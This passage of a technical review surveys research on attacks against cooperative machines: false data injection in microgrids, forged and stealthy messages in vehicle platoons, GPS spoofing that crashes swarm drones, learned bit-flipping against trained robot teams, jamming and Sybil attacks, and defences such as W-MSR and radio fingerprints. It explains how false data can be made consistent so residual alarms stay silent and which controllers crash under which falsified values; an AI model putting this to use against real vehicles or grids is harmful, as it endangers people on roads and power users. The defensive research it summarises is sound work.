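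With $n$ units, a constant error of $d$ hertz shifts the frequency by $d/n$, so the effect is smaller in a larger team. But an attacker can also vary the error. *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (2026) covers six attack patterns on ten inverter-based generators whose controllers communicate in a ring. The patterns include a fixed bias, a slow ramp, a sine wave added to both the frequency and voltage signals, and a denial-of-service attack that blocks new data. In the three-unit example, a ramp would keep raising the frequency for as long as it lasted. Blocking all updates would have no effect until demand changed. If demand then rose to 180 kilowatts, the corrections would not update and the network would be left at 49.9 hertz.

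Rajabinezhad, Khan and Zuo (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Resilient Secondary Synchronization Strategy of AC Microgrids Under Exponentially Energy-Unbounded FDI*, designed a secondary control to withstand false signals that grow exponentially. They prove that the errors in frequency, voltage and power sharing eventually enter a fixed range and stay there. They tested the design on a modified standard 34-bus test network, both in simulation and with hardware in the loop, where physical equipment exchanges signals with a simulated grid running in real time. The proof alone does not guarantee that the frequency will be correct, or that the range of error will be narrow enough for the machines plugged into the network.

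### Cars that brake on broadcast data

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together to save fuel and road space. With ordinary adaptive cruise control, a car measures the gap ahead by radar and reacts after the car in front has slowed. With cooperative adaptive cruise control, each car also broadcasts its position, speed and acceleration, so the car behind can brake sooner and follow more closely. Engineers want the platoon to have string stability, meaning that a disturbance, such as a tap on the brakes, shrinks as it passes down the line.

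In *Security vulnerabilities of connected vehicle streams and their impact on cooperative driving*, Amoozadeh, Raghuramu and colleagues (2015) showed how a forged message can destroy that property. They simulated ten cars on a single-lane highway, each following the broadcasts of the car ahead. An attacker at the roadside rebroadcast the messages with the acceleration changed to 6 m/s². The cars' speeds began to oscillate, and the swings grew from one car to the next.

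The simulated cars did not check signatures. Amoozadeh and colleagues argue that signatures would not have helped, because their attacker was an insider with a valid certificate. That is right if the insider lies about its own car, but this attacker altered other cars' messages, and one car's certificate shouldn't let it sign as another car.

Kalogiannis, Khodaei and colleagues (2022), in *Attack Impact and Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Platoons*, avoid that problem by making a genuine member of the platoon lie about itself. They simulated six cars at 50 to 150 km/h under four published controllers, in steady driving and while a car joined or left. The damage from a constant false value depended on what the controller used:

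| Controller | What it takes from the radio | False position | False speed | False acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATH | Speed and acceleration of the leader and the car ahead | No crash | Crashes | Crashes |
| Ploeg | Acceleration of the car ahead | No crash | No crash | Crashes |
| Consensus | Position and speed of the leader | Crashes | Crashes | No crash |
| Flatbed | Speed of the leader and the car ahead | No crash | Crashes | Crashes only while a car is joining |

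In a more careful attack, the leader shifted its reported position a little at each step and adjusted its reported speed and acceleration to match. When it did this while a seventh car was joining, the platoon crashed under every controller, with speed differences of about 18 to 58 km/h. Under the Consensus controller at 100 km/h, a leader that reported too low a speed caused no collision but stretched the gaps from 35 metres to 230. In some runs, the car sending false data caused a crash further back and drove on undamaged, so an attacker could cause a crash while riding in that car.

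The effect of false data also depends on whether it makes the cars ahead seem farther away or slower. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated nine cars. Each car calculates a safe acceleration relative to each of up to three cars ahead and uses the lowest. From the tenth second, the fifth car received positions that placed the cars ahead 80 metres too far forward. It sped up and hit the fourth car at 63 seconds. When it instead received a tenth of their true speeds, it slowed down, and the car behind it reached the 600-metre mark 3.87 seconds late. However, Silwal and colleagues assume that the attacker has also compromised the car's own sensors. A working radar would have shown the fourth car getting closer.

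Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, rather than one platoon. One vehicle in five was an attacker, and 150 of the others adjusted their speed to the messages they received. Of the nine groups of attacks tested, false reports of speed and motion had the most collisions, 105, compared with 66 when there was no attack. A car was acting on a false message at the time in only 17 of those 105 collisions. The study used a single traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, and four of the nine groups had slightly fewer collisions than the run without attacks, so small differences mean little.

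The traces of individual cars are better evidence. In one, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s. The car behind it, moving at 0.57 m/s, accelerated and hit it about two seconds later at 6.6 m/s.

In another trace, an attack spread through an honest car. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. The first car to receive this report began to move and truthfully broadcast its own movement, and a second car pulled away in response. The broadcast was genuine and accurate, so checking its signature or contents would have revealed nothing wrong. Only provenance, in this case a record of why the first car had moved, would have connected the second car's movement to the attacker's false report.

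### Why an alarm can stay silent

The careful attacker in the platoon succeeded by keeping its false numbers consistent with one another. The same idea can be stated exactly for power networks, where a control centre estimates the state of the grid from many meters and checks how well their readings agree.

Let $x$ be the true state, for instance a list of voltages. Let $H$ be the matrix that converts a state into the readings the meters should give, and let $e$ be ordinary measurement noise. The readings are

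$$z = Hx + e.$$

The usual least-squares estimate is $\hat x = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top z$. The alarm goes off when the size of the residual $r = z - H\hat x$ exceeds a threshold.

False data injection means feeding invented measurements or states to a controller. Suppose the attacker adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any change in the state the attacker would like the operator to see. The new estimate is

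$$(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top(z + Hc) = \hat x + c,$$

and the new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x = r.$$

The estimate has shifted by exactly $c$, but the residual is unchanged. Lowering the alarm's threshold would not help, because its input is the same as before. Liu, Ning and Reiter published this construction for power grids in 2009.

The smallest example has two meters that measure the same quantity, both reading 5. The estimate is 5 and the residual is zero. If the attacker adds 2 to both readings, the estimate becomes 7 and the residual is still zero, because the meters still agree. If the attacker can reach only one meter, the readings are 7 and 5. The estimate is then 6, and each reading differs from it by 1.

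The attacker therefore needs to know $H$ and have access to every meter whose reading the false state would change. Suppose the second meter actually counts double, so that the true readings are 5 and 10. Adding 2 to both gives 7 and 12, which no single state would produce. The best estimate is 6.2, and the readings differ from the values it predicts by 0.8 and 0.4. An attacker who knew the second meter's scale would have added 2 and 4, and the readings would have fit a state of 7 exactly. An operator can rule out this attack by securing enough meters to determine the whole state on their own, which in this example means one of the two.

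Eslami and Pirani (2025) apply the idea to cars in *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons*. Each car compares its own state with the states its neighbours report, allows for the intended spacing, and adds up the mismatches. The attacker alters messages to make the cars follow a chosen trajectory. In the simplest case, the attacker replaces the leader's messages. The followers then line up at the correct distances behind a fictitious leader, and the mismatches shrink to zero.

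Eslami and Pirani count an attack as stealthy if the mismatches vanish in the long run. This definition is lenient, since the alarm might still sound while the platoon changes course. But they also point out that the alarm sounds whenever a platoon is still settling into formation, even with no attack. An operator who has heard many such false alarms may not react to one caused by an attack.

### Plausibility checks

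The simplest defence is to reject messages that are physically impossible or that the car's own sensors contradict. A radar reading would have shown that the car reporting a speed of 46 m/s was stationary. Amoozadeh and colleagues suggest range checks of this sort and comparing readings from different sensors, such as wheel speed and engine speed.

These checks miss lies that stay within plausible limits and grow gradually. Kalogiannis and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which a detection system identified false speeds with about 40 per cent accuracy and false positions with about 85 per cent. They then tested a more elaborate check, a Kalman filter, which predicts how the car ahead should move and compares this with the incoming data. It treated honest cars as attackers every time a car joined or left the platoon, because both manoeuvres open gaps that don't occur in steady driving.

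Their own detector learns the usual gap and relative speed in steady driving, during a join and during an exit, and flags readings that match none of the three. It reached an F1 score of about 87 per cent, a clear improvement on the Kalman filter. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If both were 87 per cent, about one alarm in eight would be false and about one attack in eight would be missed. With several cars checking messages ten times a second, even a small share of false alarms could keep interrupting a platoon.

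Filters like W-MSR, which discard extreme values, need more neighbours than many platoons provide. A car that receives data only from the car ahead has nothing to compare it with.

### A secret signal in the commands

Replayed readings pass a plausibility check because they were once true. In a platoon, the attacker can replay a message in which the leader reports 30 m/s just as the leader starts to brake, and the cars behind don't slow down. A counter or timestamp in each signed message stops replays over the radio link, but not recordings fed into the sensor, because the car then signs the old reading as a new one.

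To detect replayed sensor readings, engineers add a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to the commands and check that the readings respond to it. Suppose a microgrid controller randomly nudges a battery's output up or down by a kilowatt, twenty times. A live meter shows the response to those nudges, while a recording made an hour earlier shows the response to a different sequence. The chance that two such sequences match is about one in a million. Noise makes the comparison less reliable, so in practice the controller needs larger nudges or more of them.

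Pirani and colleagues note that watermarking keeps the controller from issuing the best command it could, even when nobody is attacking. The watermark also fails against two kinds of attacker who do more than replay old readings. One adds a false offset to live readings, which still contain the machine's response to the watermark. The other can read the commands and has a good enough model of the machine to fake that response.

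### Falling back on local sensing

A car that can't trust the messages it receives by radio can ignore them and drive by radar. Amoozadeh and colleagues simulated this by jamming every message in their ten-car platoon. The cars switched to ordinary adaptive cruise control and did not crash, but their gaps at 20 m/s widened from 16 metres to 26, and they reacted more slowly to changes in speed. If each car is 5 metres long, it takes up 31 metres of lane instead of 21, so the lane carries about a third fewer cars. Kalogiannis and colleagues use a more cautious fallback, a gap of two seconds. At 100 km/h that is 56 metres, compared with 5 metres for the controllers that keep the cars closest together.

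A microgrid can also fall back on droop control by dropping the consensus layer. The three units in the example would still share the load equally, but the frequency would be 49.5 hertz.

That outcome may satisfy an attacker who only wants to cause disruption. Jamming is enough to force a platoon apart, and so is a false message crude enough to set off the alarm. The switch can also come too late, and Kalogiannis and colleagues warn that detecting an attack doesn't guarantee that the platoon escapes it. What happens before the switch depends partly on the controller. When the researchers combined false positions from one car with a drone that jammed another, platoons using the PATH and Flatbed controllers crashed. Ploeg, which can estimate the acceleration of the car ahead from radar, became unstable but did not crash. Consensus also avoided a collision by widening the gaps as soon as messages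 stopped arriving.

Local sensing still leaves a channel open to attack, because the cars respond to one another's movements. *Security of Vehicular Platooning* (Dadras, 2019), which includes work published with Gerdes and Sharma in 2015, analyses a platoon that needs no radio. Each car responds to the distance and relative speed of the cars directly ahead and behind. In an uncompromised car, the response to relative speed reduces differences in speed. If a neighbour pulls away, the car follows it and the difference fades. The attacker reverses that response in a single car, so that the car amplifies differences instead. Dadras proves that a strong enough reversal makes the platoon unstable, whichever follower position the car occupies.

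The attacker then speeds up and brakes in rhythm, as one pushes a swing, and the other cars' movements grow with each cycle. In one simulation, an attacker at the back made the cars ahead crash into the leader after about 27 seconds. The average speed difference at impact could be 60 per cent higher than if the attacker had simply accelerated into the platoon, and the energy 160 per cent higher. Every sensor reading in this attack is true, but the attack depends on cars that respond to the car behind them. Where cars respond only to the car ahead, an attacker at the back cannot affect the others, although Dadras finds that one further forward can still make the cars behind it resonate.

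### What the simulations leave out

Some simulations remove protections that a real car would have. Gaber and colleagues turned off message security, and they disabled the simulator's safe-speed check while a car was obeying commands based on its messages. These changes help explain why the simulation had 66 collisions in an hour without any attack, an unrealistically high rate. The results show how a false message can affect a car's movement, but they don't predict how many accidents an attack would cause.

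The outcome also depends on the simulated vehicle. In *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (2025), an attack at 60 seconds locks compromised cars at their current speed. In one scenario, a platoon with combustion engines collided at 75.8 seconds and an electric one at 80.2 seconds under the same attack.

Several of these studies model the radio in detail, down to individual packets, but real roads also have lorries that block the signal and other people's devices that interfere with it. A car cannot easily tell messages lost in these ways from jamming, so real platoons would probably fall back to radar more often than simulated ones, and the wider gaps would do more harm than the simulations estimate.

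The largest omission from simulations of power networks is often the protective relay, a device that disconnects equipment when the current, voltage or frequency leaves a safe range. Pirani and colleagues describe such devices as the grid's traditional safeguard against physical faults. In an attack, relays could limit the damage or help the attack succeed. In the three-unit example, a false value of 1.8 hertz in place of 0.3 would move the network to 50.6 hertz, with every unit still within its capacity. If the relays were set to disconnect the batteries at 50.5 hertz, they would protect the equipment but leave customers without power. A simulation of the controllers alone would show only a modest frequency error.

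Human operators are even harder to simulate, because a driver might brake in time or might grab the wheel at the worst moment. Al-Hashimi, Oza and colleagues studied an attack that exploits the human part of platoon control. They tested their countermeasure on a hardware testbed, where the vehicles slowed smoothly and did not collide.

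## Experiments that turn robot teams against their task

An attacker can stop a team of robots, degrade its work or steer it. Stopping ends the work, for example by making robots crash. Degrading lets the robots keep working, but more slowly or less thoroughly. Steering produces an outcome the attacker chose in advance, such as sending every robot to one particular corner. Steering is the hardest to demonstrate, because a lower team score shows that something went wrong but not that the attacker could choose what. An experimenter has to name the outcome first and then count how often the team reaches it.

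Steering the team was easy in the averaging examples because the hijacked robot only had to repeat the target value. Robots that plan routes and have their own sensors are harder to control, and most attacks tested on them stop the team or degrade its performance instead. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) argues, without testing it, that a single false "mission accomplished" message could end a drone swarm's cooperation.

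### Rewriting the messages of a trained team

In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023) attacked robots that had learned to cooperate by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score called the reward. The robots send each other messages in a code made of strings of 16 ones and zeros. They develop the code during training, so an attacker who intercepts a message doesn't know what it means.

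The attacker learns from records of what each robot observed, sent and did. Wu and colleagues assume the attacker has already obtained these records, perhaps through malware or an insecure network. It never sees the team's training or reward, and it doesn't test anything on the team while it learns. The attack has three steps.

First, it trains a copy of each robot's policy (the rule that turns observations and messages into actions) to imitate the recorded behaviour.

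Second, it infers what would hurt the team. A trained team mostly does what has paid off, so an action that it would rarely choose is probably bad for it. The attacker therefore gives itself the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \log \pi_j(a_j \mid v_j, m_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of robots and $\pi_j$ is the copy's estimate of how likely robot $j$ is to take action $a_j$, given what it sees, $v_j$, and the messages it receives, $m_j$. An action that the robot would take 90 per cent of the time earns about 0.1, and one that it would take 1 per cent of the time earns 4.6.

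Third, the attacker trains a program to choose which bits to flip. The attacker trains it on the copies to maximize later rewards as well as the immediate one, and penalizes every flip so that it learns to flip few bits.

Wu and colleagues tried this on three tasks:

- In predator-capture-prey, some robots can see the prey but the ones that must catch it are blind, and depend entirely on messages.
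- In partially observable predator-prey, each hunter sees the prey only at close range and tells the others where it is.
- In speaker-listener, one robot knows which of three coloured goals is the right one, and the other has to drive there.

In simulation, the learned attack did more damage than flipping the same number of bits at random, in all three tasks and at every number of flips. In the second task, random flips had almost no effect, however many there were, because the hunters also used their own sensors. Under the learned attack, however, hunters ignored even prey they could see.

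### What a 201 per cent cut in reward means

The trial on real robots took place in the Robotarium, a laboratory whose small wheeled robots researchers can run remotely. The rules there forbid collisions, so Wu and colleagues recorded the robots' paths and counted a contact whenever two circles drawn around the robots overlapped. In these tasks contact with the target is what the team wants. The results are averages over three runs:

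| Task | Reward, random flips | Reward, learned attack | Contacts, random flips | Contacts, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey | −0.18 | −0.71 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Partially observable predator-prey | −0.02 | −0.78 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Speaker-listener | −0.21 | −0.43 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

(The middle row averages the four hunters' individual results, because the average printed for the learned attack repeats the figures from the first task.)

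The reward falls as a robot gets farther from its target and can go below zero, so a cut can exceed 100 per cent. In speaker-listener, the reward fell from −0.21 to −0.43, a cut of 105 per cent, which means roughly that the listener was twice as far from its goal. Wu and colleagues give an average cut of 201 per cent across the three tasks on real robots, and 465 per cent in simulation. The cuts in the first and third tasks, 294 and 105 per cent, average close to 201. The cut in the second would be about 3,800 per cent because its baseline is almost zero, so the percentage is a poor summary. The contacts are easier to interpret, as the attacked robots hardly ever reached their targets.

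The 201 per cent figure is also relative to random flipping, not to an unattacked team, so it measures how much the attacker gained by learning where to flip.

Despite the paper's title, the attack severely degraded the team's performance but did not steer the team. The listener drove to the wrong colour, but the attacker's reward favoured any unusual behaviour and did not specify which wrong colour the listener should reach. An attacker who worked out which messages stood for which colours could perhaps choose the destination. Wu and colleagues also gave the team no defences, and they acknowledge that the team might notice someone collecting the data that imitation requires. Message authentication would expose the flipped bits unless the attacker had the keys.

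### Jamming a few messages at the right time

An attacker can block messages without understanding them, but it helps to know which ones matter. Kelly, Richter and Guirguis (2013), in *Stealthy Attacks on Pheromone Swarming*, studied robots that coordinate through "digital pheromones", which are modeled on ants' scent trails and stored as numbers on the cells of a shared map. Each robot puts a repellent mark on the cell it has just left and broadcasts its map, and the others tend to avoid marked cells. A fresh mark of −44 counts as −22 one cell away and −11 two cells away, and it fades with time. If the message carrying a mark doesn't arrive, another robot may drive into the same area.

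The researchers compared four jamming patterns:

- complete jamming, which blocks every message;
- half proximity, which blocks a robot's message only to robots near it;
- full proximity, which blocks its message to every robot whenever at least one is near;
- probability threshold, which blocks a message only if the loss would make the robots' maps differ enough from the true one.

In simulations with three robots, complete jamming caused the most collisions. Full proximity caused 45 to 99 per cent as many collisions, depending on the radius that counted as near, while blocking only about 10 to 50 per cent as many messages. Half proximity had little effect, because robots outside the radius still received the message and passed it on.

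Kelly and colleagues then ran the other three patterns on iRobot Create robots, on a four-by-six grid. Without jamming, the robots completed 100 steps and never collided. Complete jamming caused the first collision after 23 steps on average and blocked 46 messages. The probability threshold pattern caused it after 22 steps with 14 messages blocked, and the full proximity pattern after 14 steps with three blocked.

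Full proximity is therefore the most efficient attack on an empty grid, but the ranking depends on the task. When the researchers added a target that attracted the robots, the damage per blocked message fell by 78 per cent for full proximity and rose by 81 per cent for probability threshold, though both still outperformed complete jamming.

The collisions count as stopping if the robots cannot recover from them. When the robots did not collide, jamming still degraded the search because they repeated one another's work. The attacker had very little ability to steer them, since jammed robots visited a target more often than usual and never less often. They still had information about the attractive mark but missed the repellent marks their teammates left.

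The attacker in these experiments knew every robot's position and map, and the "jamming" happened in a server that relayed the messages. A jammer in the field would have to get the same information in time to use it. Someone defending a site may be content with complete jamming anyway. *Israel's IAI unveils 'Hypnosis' system for confusing enemy drone swarms* (Greenberg, 2026) reports on a manufacturer's ring of mobile stations that jam swarms approaching a defended area. The article covers a product launch, so it is evidence of demand more than of performance.

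### One drone's false position and another drone's crash

The next attack targets a drone's satellite positioning rather than its messages. Civilian positioning signals carry no authentication, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them and make a drone miscalculate its position. The drone then reports the wrong position to its teammates as it would a correct one. *SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) showed in simulation that this can make a teammate crash while the drone that received the false signals flies on undamaged.

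Each drone in such a swarm adds up several steering commands, which direct it toward its destination, away from obstacles and neighbours, and toward the group. The balance between these commands works well in normal flight, but a false position can upset it. Suppose a drone is about to pass an obstacle on the right when a teammate falsely appears to drift away. The command to close the gap pulls the drone sideways. If that command outweighs the one to avoid the obstacle, the drone hits it.

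SwarmFuzz is a testing tool that searches for a pair of drones, one to deceive and one to crash, and for a timing that works. The timing matters because too short a deception leaves the second drone passing on its original side, while too long a deception sends it safely round the other. An extended study, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, reports success in 21 to 74 per cent of missions for the original tool, with an average of 48.8 per cent, against a control method known as Vicsek. Against a second method, Olfati-Saber, the tool found nothing. An operator might have concluded that Olfati-Saber was safe, but a new version of the tool then broke it more often than Vicsek:

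| Drones | Vicsek, 5 m error | Vicsek, 10 m error | Olfati-Saber, 5 m error | Olfati-Saber, 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 49% | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 87% | 99% |
| 15 | 83% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

Each figure is the share of 100 simulated missions in which the tool found at least one attack that made a drone crash or get stuck, not the chance that a given attempt would succeed. The tool could rerun a mission until an attack worked, but a real attacker gets one try and has to deal with wind, which the simulation leaves out. With five drones and a 10-metre error, choosing the drones and the timing at random succeeded in 8 per cent of missions, compared with 49 per cent for the original tool. The attacker must also know the swarm's route, its control method and the position of the obstacle.

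The attack gets past several defences. Encryption doesn't stop it, because the attacker never touches the messages. Yao and colleagues note that most detectors ignore position errors below 10 metres, which ordinary satellite positioning can produce without an attack. Methods for catching Byzantine members look for drones that send different information to different neighbours, but here every neighbour receives the same wrong position.

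Larger swarms were more vulnerable because they were more crowded. By contrast, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication*, found that when agents pool what their sensors perceive, an altered message did less harm as the number of honest agents grew. The two results are compatible because each additional honest agent supplies evidence against the false message, while an additional drone in a tight formation mostly gives the others something else to collide with.

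The attacks degrade the mission by stopping individual drones. They involve a little steering, since the second drone has to go where the obstacle is, but the tool can use any pair of drones that works. An attacker might also lead a swarm off course without a crash, which Inside GNSS's *Breaking the Formation* mentions alongside collision and collapse.

*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) took a similar search beyond simulation. Its tool, Raven, searches for false data that stays within normal sensor noise. The researchers tested it on two collision-avoidance methods and on palm-sized Crazyflie drones. A single false data item could push robots off course or make them collide. The attacks Raven searches for include herding, which means literally steering the robots.

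### Closer to a chosen outcome

An attacker can also influence where robots go by falsifying their information about what is left to do. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) simulated eight drones mapping a building, one of them compromised. The drones share their maps, and each announces which unexplored edge it is heading for so that no two go to the same place. The compromised drone invents teammates and uses their identities to claim edges, which keeps the real drones away, and to send made-up scans.

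Without an attack, the drones explored 99.8 per cent of the space. Eight crude fakes, which reported walls at random distances, left a quarter of it unexplored on average. The figure was 45 per cent in offices, where a few doorways lead to all the rooms, and 8 per cent in open forest. More careful fakes, which reported plausible rooms and passed on mostly genuine data, were stealthier but did less damage here. In one office mission with four of these careful fakes, the team stopped after 233 seconds with 72 per cent of the office explored, although nothing had crashed and every message had arrived.

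One version of the attack sent the fakes to important openings, such as the shafts between floors, to report walls across them. In three-storey buildings, the drones then explored 82.3 per cent of the space on average and 34.6 per cent on the worst map. Mahesh and colleagues programmed this attacker to close off whichever opening had the most unexplored space behind it, so they measured the overall loss of coverage. But the same false reports could presumably hide one particular room, which would be more useful to a burglar or a soldier than a large unexplored area somewhere else.

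An attacker first has to compromise a drone or impersonate one. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who holds a genuine key for one drone, recovered from a crash site, leaked by a supplier or passed on by an insider. It argues that using the key to impersonate the drone over the network is cheaper and less risky than flying a decoy. Some commercially available robots can also infect one another over Bluetooth.

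The clearest case of steering on real robots used no messages. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, tested ten small e-puck2 robots in an arena where they had learned to gather in one place. One of the ten was hostile and could influence the others only by how it moved. Its only aim was to keep the group apart, which it had learned to do in simulation without access to the other robots' internal models. Under four earlier attack methods, the honest robots gathered as usual and the hostile one drove away. Under the new method, one of the nine honest robots left the majority and joined the attacker.

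*Crowd Vetting* (2020) analyses how hostile robots could drive a whole flock away from the vehicle it is following. Each robot keeps its distance from its neighbours, so hostile robots in the right positions can make this avoidance outweigh the flock's movement towards the vehicle. The effect is stronger if they also invent extra robots.

*How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a case of steering in the field, in which, by Lithuania's account, Russia diverted Ukrainian drones onto allied soil. That account involves interference with the drones themselves rather than with messages between members of a team.

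### Attackers that learn

Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that military drone teams will face adversaries that also use learning systems. Engineers usually design decentralised teams to cope with lost messages and noisy sensors, assuming these errors are random and tend to cancel out. A learning adversary could instead feed the drones small, plausible errors that all push in the same direction, and time them for when drones hand over tasks or change plans. If the drones also learn from experience, the false information would shape their later behaviour. The adversary would also adapt to the defenders' changes.

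The argument is reasonable, but Imani and Lan offer no experiment to support it. Other work supports parts of it. Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn which bits to change from recordings alone, and Li and colleagues showed that hostile behaviour learned in simulation can still work on real robots. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), a learned jammer made a simulated quadrotor fail with 0.47 to 0.68 seconds of jamming. Jamming at regular intervals took 0.92 seconds, and a simple rule that responded to the drone's state took at least 1.75. The learned jammer still did better than these methods when its observations were noisy, and when it could observe the drone's position but not its speed. However, the experiment used a single drone, so it did not test coordination.

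Choosing the timing and target of an attack on a team can also make it more effective, though not consistently. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) point out that an attack can change an agent's action without doing much damage. If an agent rates its three possible actions at 10, 9.5 and 2, pushing it from the first to the second counts as a successful attack but barely harms the team. They therefore aim for the action the agent rates worst, or weight each action by how much worse it is than the best. They also calculate which messages, agent and moments are most sensitive to interference. In simulated navigation, hunting and traffic tasks, these methods improved the attack in half of thirty scenarios, even though the attacker had complete knowledge of the team's internal models. The same problem probably affects the attack by Wu and colleagues, since an action can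 be unusual without being harmful.

None of these experiments tested the case that most worries Imani and Lan, in which an adversary and a team keep adapting to each other. Li and colleagues stopped both sides from learning before the robots entered the arena, and the team that Wu and colleagues attacked could not respond. Simple rules also did a good deal of damage without any learning. Full-proximity jamming requires only detecting when two robots are close, and the crudest invented drones hid more of the building than the careful ones.

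## Experiments with defences for robot teams

W-MSR, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, needs a well-connected network. Robots lose links as they drive apart, which they must do for tasks such as searching a building. A moving team therefore also needs a controller that keeps its network well connected.

### Keeping the network robust on the move

The simplest controller fixes which robots must stay in range of each other, but a fixed pattern may not fit through a narrow corridor. In *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions*, Lee and Panagou (2024) let the links change as long as the network passes a test. Their teams consist of leaders, which broadcast a set value, and followers, which must adopt it even though some members lie. The test first marks all the leaders, then repeatedly marks every follower that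 has at least $r$ marked neighbours until no more qualify. If every follower ends up marked, the network is *strongly r-robust*.

When each robot has at most $F$ malicious neighbours, $r = 2F+1$ is enough, because a follower then has at least $F+1$ honest marked neighbours, one more than W-MSR can drop on either side.

A controller can't steer by a test that jumps from pass to fail when a link breaks. Lee and Panagou replace it with a smooth margin $h$, which shrinks as robots approach the limit of their radio range. In its simplest form, the condition on the margin is

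$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, a margin of 0.4 may fall by up to 0.4 per second, but a margin of 0.04 by only 0.04 per second, so it never reaches zero. At each moment the controller takes the movement that the task calls for and makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

The hardware trial used eight Crazyflie drones with a communication range of 2.5 metres. Four were honest leaders, three were honest followers, and one follower broadcast a new random value every half-second. In three set-ups (leaders trying to scatter, a narrow space, and several obstacles), the network stayed strongly 3-robust and the honest followers adopted the leaders' value. However, a single computer calculated every drone's movement, including that of the dishonest follower, using 15 motion-capture cameras. The trial therefore didn't test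 a hijacked drone that flies out of place, or a team without a trusted central computer.

Keeping the network robust limits how far a team can spread out. In a simulation of 14 robots whose leaders had orders to scatter, the leaders stopped moving apart after about four seconds, and the followers gathered in the middle to hold the network together. The effect on speed is less clear. With the new controller, 15 simulated robots got through two obstacle courses in 11.7 and 11.8 seconds, compared with 13.5 and 12.4 for an earlier controller that also let links change. Teams that had to preserve a randomly chosen set of links failed in 36 of 50 attempts on one course and 18 of 50 on the other, and averaged more than 45 seconds when they succeeded. The comparison did not include an unprotected team, so it shows that the new controller is faster than the alternatives but not how much robustness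 slows a team down.

Lee and Panagou then removed the central computer in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025). They prove that W-MSR brings $n$ robots to agreement, despite up to $F$ malicious ones, if every honest robot keeps at least $F + \lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ neighbours ($F$ plus half the team, rounded down). A robot can count its own neighbours, but to avoid leaving other robots with too few, it also needs to know how well connected they are, so the robots broadcast that too.

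This gives a hijacked robot another number to misreport. In simulations with 11 robots, two of them malicious, each honest robot had to keep seven neighbours. When the malicious robots understated their connections, the honest robots stayed close to them and the whole team bunched up. Overstating the connections made the team spread out further. The honest robots reached agreement in both cases, but a malicious robot could still restrict where they went. The proof covers only misreports by a constant amount, and it assumes that malicious robots move like honest ones. It also requires many neighbours. In a team of 100 with two malicious robots, each honest robot needs 52 others within range.

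Some robot teams already have a network that suits W-MSR. Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*, studied robots that divide up an area by assigning each robot the points closest to it. If robots with adjoining areas exchange messages, W-MSR withstands one liar, and if they also exchange messages with their neighbours' neighbours, it withstands two. The robots don't have to calculate anything to check this. But in a simulation of 100 robots with two liars and $F$ set to 1, only the basic network settled on a safe value. The honest robots in the network with extra links converged on a liar's value, probably because more of them received messages from both liars. An operator who underestimates the number of liars may therefore be better off with fewer links.

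W-MSR is also harder to use with exploring robots, because it can only compare estimates of the same thing and each robot measures a different place. In *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning*, Wehbe and Williams (2022) have the robots explore separately and meet periodically where their radios are most likely to form a robust network. At each meeting, the robots apply W-MSR to two numbers that describe how strongly and how smoothly the measured quantity varies across the map. This protects the team's general picture of the terrain, but it can't expose a false reading from a place only one robot visited.

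### The Sybil attack and radio fingerprints

Any rule that counts robots depends on each identity belonging to a different robot. Suppose nine robots vote on which of two exits to take, and one hostile robot votes against the other eight. It should lose by eight votes to one, but if it also votes under nine invented names, it wins by ten to eight. This is a Sybil attack. Raising $F$ in W-MSR is a poor defence against it, because the attacker can invent names freely, while each increase in $F$ requires the operator to add more real robots and more links between them.

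Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, relied on the fact that one attacker's invented robots all transmit from the same place. A radio signal reaches a receiver both directly and by reflecting off walls and objects. The strength of the signal from each direction forms a fingerprint of the sender's position, and the sender cannot control how the room reflects its signal. A directional antenna would be too bulky for a small drone, so the receiving robot spins in place and combines many readings from two ordinary Wi-Fi antennas.

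An attacker might try to look like several robots by changing its transmission power from one message to the next. The receiver therefore uses the ratio of the two antennas' readings, $h_1/h_2$. If a change in power multiplies both readings by $\chi$, the ratio stays the same, because $\chi h_1/\chi h_2 = h_1/h_2$.

The receiver then gives each sender $i$ a confidence score between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i = \beta_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1 - \gamma_{ij}).$$

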